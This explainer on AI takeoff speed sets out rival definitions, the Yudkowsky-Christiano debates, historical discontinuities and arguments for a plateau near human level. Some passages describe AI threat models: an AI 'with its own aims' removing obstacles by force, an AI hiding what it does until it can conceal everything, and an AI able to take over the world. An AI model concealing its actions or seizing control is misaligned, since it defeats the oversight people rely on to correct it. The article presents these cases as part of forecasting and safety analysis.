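# AI takeoff speed: will progress stall near human level, slow down, or be held back by compute?

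## What is takeoff speed, and what are the rival views?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Human-level AI can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff speed is how long takeoff lasts, given stated start and end points. Researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI have argued over it for years because it affects how much time people would have to notice and correct mistakes, from none if takeoff took days to a great deal if it took decades.

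Takeoff speed is easy to confuse with "timelines", the term for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Someone could expect human-level AI in three years and fairly ordinary decades after it, or expect it in 2060 and superintelligence a few months later. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do), suspects that many people who worry little about AI now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual label for human-level AI) within a few years but think it will transform the world very slowly. This may partly be a matter of wording, because people with the very shortest timelines often use "AGI" to mean a less capable system, from which superintelligence would take longer to reach.

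### Good's argument

The case for a fast takeoff goes back to a paragraph by the British statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back further, to a 1959 paper by Good, and quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip human powers.

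In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out that the process repeats, a step Good left implicit. Each AI system builds another that is better than itself at AI research, which is called recursive self-improvement. The argument implies that AI systems would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how fast. The speed also depends on how large each improvement is and how long each round takes.

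Good's premises are consistent with both steady growth and an explosion, depending on how long each new machine takes to build. As a toy example, suppose each machine is 10% better than its maker. If each one takes a year to build, ability grows about 2.6-fold in ten years, which is fast but not an explosion. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series fits within two years. No real process could keep that up, and Ord expects something to stop the growth well before infinity.

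Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records failed AI predictions, includes this one. The miss counts against Good's timeline but has little bearing on the argument about speed, since by 2000 no one had built a machine that could test it.

### Four definitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs into three classes by how long it takes to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts regards these classes as close to common usage, but adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. People now often call a takeoff of several months "fast", though it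 would be moderate in Bostrom's terms.

The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out the ratio behind these classes, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how difficult that is. If effort rises tenfold while difficulty doubles, the system improves five times as fast. Bostrom expected effort to climb steeply after "crossover", the point after which most of the system's further improvement comes from its own work. The ratio is true by definition, so all of the disagreement is about how effort and difficulty change.

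Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic output rather than intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expected a slow takeoff. Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and 100% to double in one. The world economy now grows about 3% a year, a rate at which it takes more than two decades to double.

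Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned the test into a scale in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), based on the ratio between one doubling time and the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. By this measure, economic history has mostly been slow. The doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and those between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between about 2 and 3.

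Davidson's main measure is the time from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020, so a task that takes up a tenth of a well-paid lawyer's hours counts for more than one that takes up a tenth of a clerk's. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and reorganisation would be profitable, and that organisations could finish it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people doing those tasks. Davidson admits that none of this can be measured directly today, and whether AI has already passed the 20% mark is debatable.

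The last of the four definitions comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. It covers the period from the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems and lose its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. An AI could be excellent at AI research and still a poor lawyer, so this period can begin well before AI reaches human level at most other tasks.

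### One timeline, several answers

In one hypothetical scenario, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030. Businesses adopt it, and world output doubles between the start of 2032 and the start of 2036. In January 2036 a company has a SAR. By April AI can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, by July it beats top experts at virtually everything, and by December it is radically superintelligent. World output first doubles within a single year in 2038.

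| Definition | What it measures | Result for this timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to radical superintelligence | 8 months: moderate |
| Christiano | Whether output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | It does: slow |
| Davidson | Time from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% | 6 years 3 months: fairly slow |
| Lifland and colleagues | Time from SAR to TED-AI | 6 months: fast, as people now use the word |

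So two people could agree on every event in this timeline and still disagree about whether takeoff was fast. Suppose instead that governments keep AI out of most workplaces until 2038, so that output grows at 3% a year until then and doubles within a year afterwards. Takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's test, even though every AI system would be as capable as before and the other three results would be unchanged.

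The word "slow" can also mislead because a slow takeoff means larger effects earlier. If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2036, 2034 may look much like the present in a fast takeoff, while in a slow one AI will already have spent years changing work, science and probably war. By a slow takeoff, Christiano meant that weaker systems would already have radically transformed the world before anyone built powerful AGI. This comparison assumes the same arrival date in both cases, but Davidson points out that, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a slower takeoff brings it sooner because capable early systems do more to speed up the research.

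Growth can still be fast in a "slow" takeoff. A LessWrong post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, illustrates this with an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. If human output is one unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, raising the total from two to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81 of a unit, so the total grew from about one unit to two over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete that doubling, so the takeoff just qualifies as slow.

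### Capabilities and effects

Davidson calls the growth in what AI could do "capabilities takeoff" and the growth in what it changes "impact takeoff". There are good reasons to expect effects on the economy to lag behind capabilities. Computers and the internet took decades to show up noticeably in growth figures. Workers and firms that stand to lose will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to AI they have reason to trust. Physical equipment also limits output. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion summary, Davidson guesses that capability will take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, and that the corresponding spread of AI that people have aligned with their aims will take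 about ten.

AI's impact could also grow faster than its capabilities. Very capable AI might get past obstacles that held up weaker systems, for instance by honestly persuading regulators that it is safe. In the worst case, the obstacles remain until AI with its own aims removes them by force, and nearly all of the impact comes at once.

Growth figures therefore give poor warning, since dangerous abilities may exist long before they affect the economy. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, distinguishes between when AI gains some ability, when it changes the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. The third can happen before the first two show up in statistics.

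### What goes into AI progress

How fast AI improves depends on research labour, compute, data and algorithms. Research labour is the work of having ideas, writing code and interpreting results, and AI now does a growing share of it. Compute is the computing power developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. The part used to test ideas is called experiment compute. Data is the text, recordings and practice tasks that models learn from. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into ability. Better algorithms come from research, so they depend on labour and experiment compute.

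Effective compute combines two of these by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer trains its next model with four times as much compute, using algorithms that get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute rises twelvefold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the same product but calls algorithmic gains "compute multipliers", the term used by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

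Measured in effective compute, the length of takeoff is the size of the gap to be crossed divided by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do 100% of cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing that gap takes four years, and if it grows a hundredfold a year, it takes two. But a single scale doesn't capture how uneven AI's abilities are. AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so it might reach 20% early through its particular strengths, and the remaining tasks might then be very hard to automate. Davidson gives this as the main reason takeoff might be long. Data is also hard to fit on this scale. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has no separate term for data and in effect assumes that it improves in proportion to algorithms.

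Good's loop is complete when AI supplies the research labour. More labour can improve algorithms within weeks, but building a chip factory takes longer. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore treats better software, better chip technology and greater chip production as separate feedback loops with different time lags. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

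### The four views

**A stall near human level.** On this view, progress levels off around the ability of skilled people, or AI that automates research turns out not to matter very much. Cotra attributes something like the second version to most sceptics of extreme AI risk, without naming any. They think automated science would make research go modestly faster, or would only keep it from slowing down. It is harder to find named people who think progress will stop near human level. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the *AI 2027* scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", as The Independent reported, but rejecting that scenario doesn't commit him to a ceiling at human level. Ord expects growth to flatten eventually, but notes that it might do so many orders of magnitude above where it started.

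On the **slow climb** view, AI keeps improving past human level, but over years in which the rest of the world changes along with it. Christiano was long its best-known proponent. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, and the writer Kevin Kelly argued that slower processes would soon limit the gains from faster thinking. In Cotra's version, AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only once machines have also taken over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. Even in this version, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Christiano has since changed his view, and in the November 2026 lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*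 (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development. That would leave very little time for a four-year doubling first.

One view is that **compute sets the pace of progress**. On this view, AI can supply almost any amount of research labour, but testing ideas takes chips, so progress goes about as fast as the supply of compute allows. People with quite different overall forecasts give this some weight. In some runs of the AI Futures Project's model, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence does not arrive until more compute is available. Davidson counts the difficulty of expanding chip production among the reasons takeoff might last more than five years. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano grants that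 machine learning faces more compute bottlenecks than mathematics, where AI has recently advanced very quickly, but he still thinks machine learning could see similar gains.

On the **fast takeoff** view, once AI can do AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, and years of progress happen in months or less. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* developed the idea from Good's paragraph, and Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The most definite current advocates are Lifland and colleagues. In November 2026 they forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Their biggest reason was a METR report, which found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for this. Mother Jones'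 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who objected that the published report "is missing too much".

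## Will human-level AI arrive as a sudden jump or a gradual climb?

A sudden jump happens when one system can do far more than the best system before it. Takeoff can still be fast without jumps if each system is only somewhat better than the last but the improvements come quickly. Most of today's arguments about jumps go back to a debate in 2008.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Late that year, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence might depend on a few deep insights. If so, he argued, a small team that found the last of them could build a system that could redesign itself and might overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He called this "FOOM".

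Hanson thought intelligence came from many small innovations, most of them useful only for particular tasks. No team could find them all, so developers would trade with and copy each other, as firms do in other industries, and no project would get far ahead. He still expected growth to speed up. Farming and then industry had each made the economy grow many times faster, and another such change might cut the economy's doubling time to weeks or months.

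Hanson expected that change to come from computer copies of human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, so Hanson's position matters less than it did in 2008, according to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The post describes Christiano as the new leading gradualist, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

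### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argued for a gradual climb in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would also transform the world and affect economic growth and military power nearly as much. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed.

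Christiano expected a gradual climb partly because of money. Suppose a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone would have had good reason to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform the world, because it would earn enormous profits in those six months. He also expected the field to be crowded by then. Large, cheap improvements are easiest to find where few people have looked, so few should be left after trillions of dollars of research.

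Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano live. He mostly accepted the first premise but rejected the second, arguing that a system with 95% of the technology might have much less than 10% of the effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). For example, no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Similarly, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Yudkowsky chose extreme cases, so they show that such gaps occur but provide little evidence of how common they are.

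### Apes, atomic piles and missing parts

The best-known counterexample to gradual progress is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains closely resemble human ones, yet humans can build spacecraft and chimpanzees can't build anything close. Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that an ability can change very abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers, by contrast, want usefulness at every stage, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than a real one.

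Yudkowsky thought this explained how evolution might have missed the intermediate stages, but didn't show that any exist. Evolution adds a few genes at a time. Brains it had selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of nuclear engineering, so some designs must gain a huge range of new abilities from a small change. Yudkowsky granted that AI might take another route. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already handle a wide range of text tasks, though shallowly.

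Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy is about the moment when a single pile of nuclear fuel goes from nearly inert to highly reactive. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each one causes. The reaction dies out if this factor is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 rounds if it is 1.001. This change is easy to confuse with the jump in explosive power between 1940, when no one had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, and 1945, when the best was 4,500 times as powerful.

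A tiny change in the pile therefore greatly changes the eventual result. Growth just past the threshold can still be slow, because at 1.0001 the same growth takes ten times as many rounds. Christiano made a similar point about self-improving AI. If some system could achieve runaway growth in a day, then years earlier a system could have done it in a month, and the runaway growth would have started then. AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and it would be odd if this happened only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

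Progress could also jump if AI lacked a single component that everything else depended on, and someone found it. Yudkowsky's example was a system that fails until someone tells its developers about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but not to the leading ones, which have already made the easy improvements. He also argued that if generality is so valuable, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible, but asked what would happen when someone gave such a system 100 times as much compute.

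*Foom and Doom 1*, a later defence of the missing-component view, argues that a slow takeoff requires at least one obstacle that takes years to remove. Gradualists can say of any one component that, if it were easy to find, something else would limit progress, but they can't say this of every component.

According to a reply to that post, going from a skilled human level (about 2 standard deviations above the median person) to a strongly superhuman one (about 7.5) might take only 30 to 300 times as much compute, given algorithms suited to each scale. In practice, by the reply's estimate, a tenfold increase in compute would add about 1.2 standard deviations once AI matches top humans. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute, so AI would still be far from strongly superhuman after the missing component was found.

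### How often past technologies jumped

Both sides appeal to history. To check the history, AI Impacts collected 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years early it came compared with the previous trend. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the machine came 95 years early.

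The study counts a jump as a discontinuity if it equals more than 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as a large one if it equals more than 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity and 15 had a large one. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

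| Event | Record | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
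| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

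These numbers overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even so, large robust discontinuities accounted for only 14% of the progress in an average trend. The results also depend on which curve is used to represent past progress. Growth in ship size was already accelerating before the *Great Eastern*, and compared with that accelerating trend, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

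Several of the ten involved a threshold, as *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) explains for aircraft. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Planes kept getting faster, so by the time one had the range, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped even though speed and range had both improved gradually. Yudkowsky's claim that smooth technical progress can have sudden effects is right in cases like this.

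Other findings support Christiano's view. Discontinuities were most common in features that weren't the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of that kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the rest. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large discontinuity. That is what we would expect if progress is smoother where people work hardest for it, though six trends are very few. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of even ten years.

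Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano's main complaint in 2021 was that Yudkowsky claimed past surprises had proved him right without predicting what would happen next. The two looked for something to bet on and found it surprisingly hard. Yudkowsky's most confident predictions were about the very end of the process, when it would be too late to collect on a bet.

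That November they found one testable disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for secondary-school students. Christiano recorded the forecasts early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky gave more than a 16% chance that AI would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave that an 8% chance, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

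AI then improved quickly. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, solved four of the six problems in 2024. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five, just enough for gold. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), its model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as human contestants, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that AI had won gold. Both models failed on problem 6, the hardest by Christiano's rule, so the 4% event didn't happen.

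The result is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. If AI had failed, the same calculation would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one. Christiano thought even the two-to-one update might be too large, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

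The IMO result is even weaker evidence about jumps. Christiano had warned in advance that few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would say little against smooth progress in crowded fields. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Going from four problems to five in a year looks more like a steep climb than a jump. Still, Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the slow, smooth gains from making models larger.

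### Steep but continuous

Progress without jumps can still be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is extremely steep. Assuming no jumps, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and about a 60% chance that it would last less than five.

Part of Davidson's reasoning uses the chimpanzee comparison without assuming a missing component. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Perhaps a chimpanzee couldn't do even 20% of human cognitive tasks, however well evolution had prepared it for them. If so, a model might need to be only three times larger to go from 20% of tasks to all of them. Larger models also need more training data, so this would take about ten times as much compute. Davidson's best guess for the gap is about 10,000 times as much. If compute grew tenfold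 a year, AI would cross the smaller gap in one year instead of four.

Christiano's account of gradual progress includes a similar acceleration. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he expected AI at some point to double the overall speed of AI research, after allowing for every bottleneck. The next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three months. Each system would be only modestly better than the last, but people would have less and less time between systems.

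Economic growth figures can lag far behind AI's abilities, so progress that looks steady on benchmarks for years might look sudden in the economy.

### What happened between 2023 and 2026

So far, AI has approached human level much more as Christiano expected than as Yudkowsky did in 2008. In 2021 the two disagreed about Codex, OpenAI's new coding model. Christiano thought it wasn't useful yet but would improve steadily, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and doubling annually. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two. Coding tools did become steadily more useful over many versions, but their sales grew much faster than Christiano predicted. Even five doublings of $10 million make only $320 million, and single products were earning more than that in 2025.

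Investment followed the same pattern. Christiano estimated in 2021 that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research, and expected the figure to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky's model more or less ruled out that growth. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions a year, mostly on data centres. No small team with a secret insight has left everyone else behind, either. Google and OpenAI reached Olympiad gold in the same month by solving the same five problems.

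Hanson was right about the competition but wrong about specialisation. The same general models now write code, prove theorems and hold conversations, and OpenAI said that its Olympiad result didn't come from a narrow, task-specific method. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2021 that GPT-3 refuted Hanson on this point, and admitted that progress had needed even less special design than he himself had expected.

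Christiano made mistakes too. For example, he expected rivals to erode the high markup that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could charge, but Nvidia's profits have grown enormously. A company can evidently keep a large lead for years even when everyone can see the rewards in its field. This weakens the argument that competition alone prevents one AI developer from pulling ahead.

None of this rules out a later jump. Yudkowsky said that the decisive system might be a strange prototype at the edge of the field, and that little needs to happen before it appears. That makes the view hard to refute, but it also means that Yudkowsky can't claim much credit for predicting the progress of the past few years. *Foom and Doom 1* also treats the missing component as undiscovered.

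Yudkowsky's forecast for the economy has held up better. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep world output close to its trend until the very end, and so far it has stayed there. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. This resembles the first of the doublings Christiano described, though at one company and not across the field. If the next doublings follow as quickly as Christiano suggested they might, takeoff would be fast by his own test, even if no system was ever a great leap beyond the last.

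## Could progress stall near human level?

People who expect AI to level off near human ability could mean several things. Ability might have a ceiling not far above the best people. The ceiling might come from the training method, if a system that learns from human work can't surpass the people who did it. Or AI might keep improving, but only in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check answers easily. Evidence against one of these claims doesn't necessarily count against the others.

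### Room above the brain

Some tasks have a ceiling near human level. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. Weather forecasts are limited instead by small measurement errors, which grow until a forecast for a particular day months ahead is worthless, however clever the forecaster. If most valuable work were like these tasks, superintelligence would make little difference. But in science and engineering the best people are far more productive than ordinary professionals, and their successors still find large improvements, so this work is probably not close to its ceiling.

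The range of human intelligence also looks narrow compared with the differences between species. A great physicist and an ordinary adult have brains of nearly the same size and structure, and they would be close together on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees. It would be a coincidence if the limit of possible intelligence lay just above the human range. Chess supports only part of this argument. Programs took about three decades to go from playing like weak tournament players in the late 1960s to beating the world champion in a match in 1997, so the human range in chess wasn't narrow for them. But they didn't slow down at the top of it, and a chess program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human.

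The brain works under limits that an AI developer doesn't face. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and can't add neurons when a problem is hard. A very large data centre draws a gigawatt, enough to power 50 million brains. This shows that physics allows far more thinking than one brain can do, but it isn't a forecast, because no one knows how to build a machine that does a brain's work on a brain's energy.

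Signals in the brain are slow too. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres a second, while light travels through optical fibre at about 200 million. A nerve signal takes a millisecond or so to cross a brain, and in that time light could travel 250 kilometres through fibre. Bostrom made similar comparisons in *Superintelligence*. They don't include the delays that switching and memory add, but they suggest that a machine could be far larger than a brain and still work as one system.

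Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much further AI could improve through software alone. It starts with an AI that can automate AI research and took 10^28 arithmetic operations to train. By its estimate, training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, which implies that a person learns with roughly 10^24 operations. Better data and learning algorithms might go further, for a total gain of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. The upper end involves a lot of guesswork. The first four factors of ten are better supported because people already learn that efficiently, although no one knows exactly how many operations a brain performs.

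### What imitation can teach

The argument about human data is more serious, since it concerns how developers actually train models.

A language model first learns by imitation. The training software gives it the start of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software then computes a penalty, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the human writer chose, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this penalty. After trillions of repetitions, the model continues text much as people would. Developers then use the same procedure on demonstrations, which are good answers they pay experts to write.

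The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation, including the wrong ones. Suppose 70% of people who answer a question make the same mistake and 30% get it right. A model that makes the mistake 70% of the time has an average penalty of about 0.61. If the model instead gives the right answer 95% of the time, its average penalty rises to about 2.1, so training pushes it back towards the mistake.

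Training a model to imitate human text doesn't limit it to the level of an average person. When most people answer a question correctly, a developer can have the model always give its most probable answer, which removes the scattered errors of individuals. The model also learns from every field at once, which no person can do. Yudkowsky has pointed out that predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but to predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it. But imitation teaches a model little about how to do research better than the best researchers.

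The supply of text is also running short. People write new text at a fairly steady pace, while developers have repeatedly multiplied the size of their training sets. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 projection by Villalobos and colleagues that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

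Demonstrations become scarce for a different reason. Chemists can show a model how to do their own work, but no one can write out a worked example of research that is beyond every chemist. Even at human level, few people can provide the best demonstrations. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training tasks for leading AI developers. To train models against one kind of attack, the company needs experts at carrying out such attacks, and it can hire only so many of them.

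If imitation were the only way to train AI, these would be good reasons to expect a plateau.

### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own successful attempts instead of on demonstrations. The developer gives the model a problem, and the model makes many attempts at it. A program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Suppose 2 attempts in 100 succeed on some kind of problem. After training on those two, perhaps 10 in 100 succeed, and the model occasionally solves harder problems that it never solved before, which the developer can then use for further training.

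The people involved don't have to be able to solve the problems. The method needs only a model that sometimes succeeds and a checker that recognises success, and checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, so developers usually start with a model that has already learned a great deal by imitation.

Games were the first clear success. AlphaZero, which Google's AI lab DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games. It learned by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. It mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer. For the board game Go, DeepMind trained a related program, AlphaGo Zero, through self-play and another network to imitate expert players. The imitator was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within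 a day of training.

### Mathematics beyond the mathematicians

AlphaZero's results in chess left open whether the method would work for research, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. Mathematics is a good test because proofs can be checked almost as reliably as the result of a game. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer verifies every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that the hard part is writing the proof in enough detail, since human authors skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of earlier work. Mathematicians expected a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. Claude finished one in 11 days and proved 30,300 smaller theorems in the process.

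Humans had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that AI has also helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026.

Two of them come from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard methods take about n³. After decades of work, researchers had found only slight speedups that left both exponents unchanged. Many came to assume that nothing better was possible, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems must be hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the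 assumption for both problems with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

Claude discovered the central algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input.

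The algorithm computes only selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Claude adapted a method from 1982 that splits the multiplication into a branching tree of smaller calculations. The new version skips every branch that isn't needed for a selected entry, and most of the proof shows that few enough branches remain. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind, mainly as evidence that this kind of problem was hard. With the new algorithm, the same conversions make 3SUM and shortest paths faster to solve.

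Alman and Vassilevska Williams, both experts on matrix multiplication, had tried similar approaches without success. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, and Claude then verified the main results in Lean. The practical gain is negligible, because for a list of a million numbers the smaller exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm's overheads would make a real program slower. The result matters because it settled a question on which generations of experts had made almost no progress.

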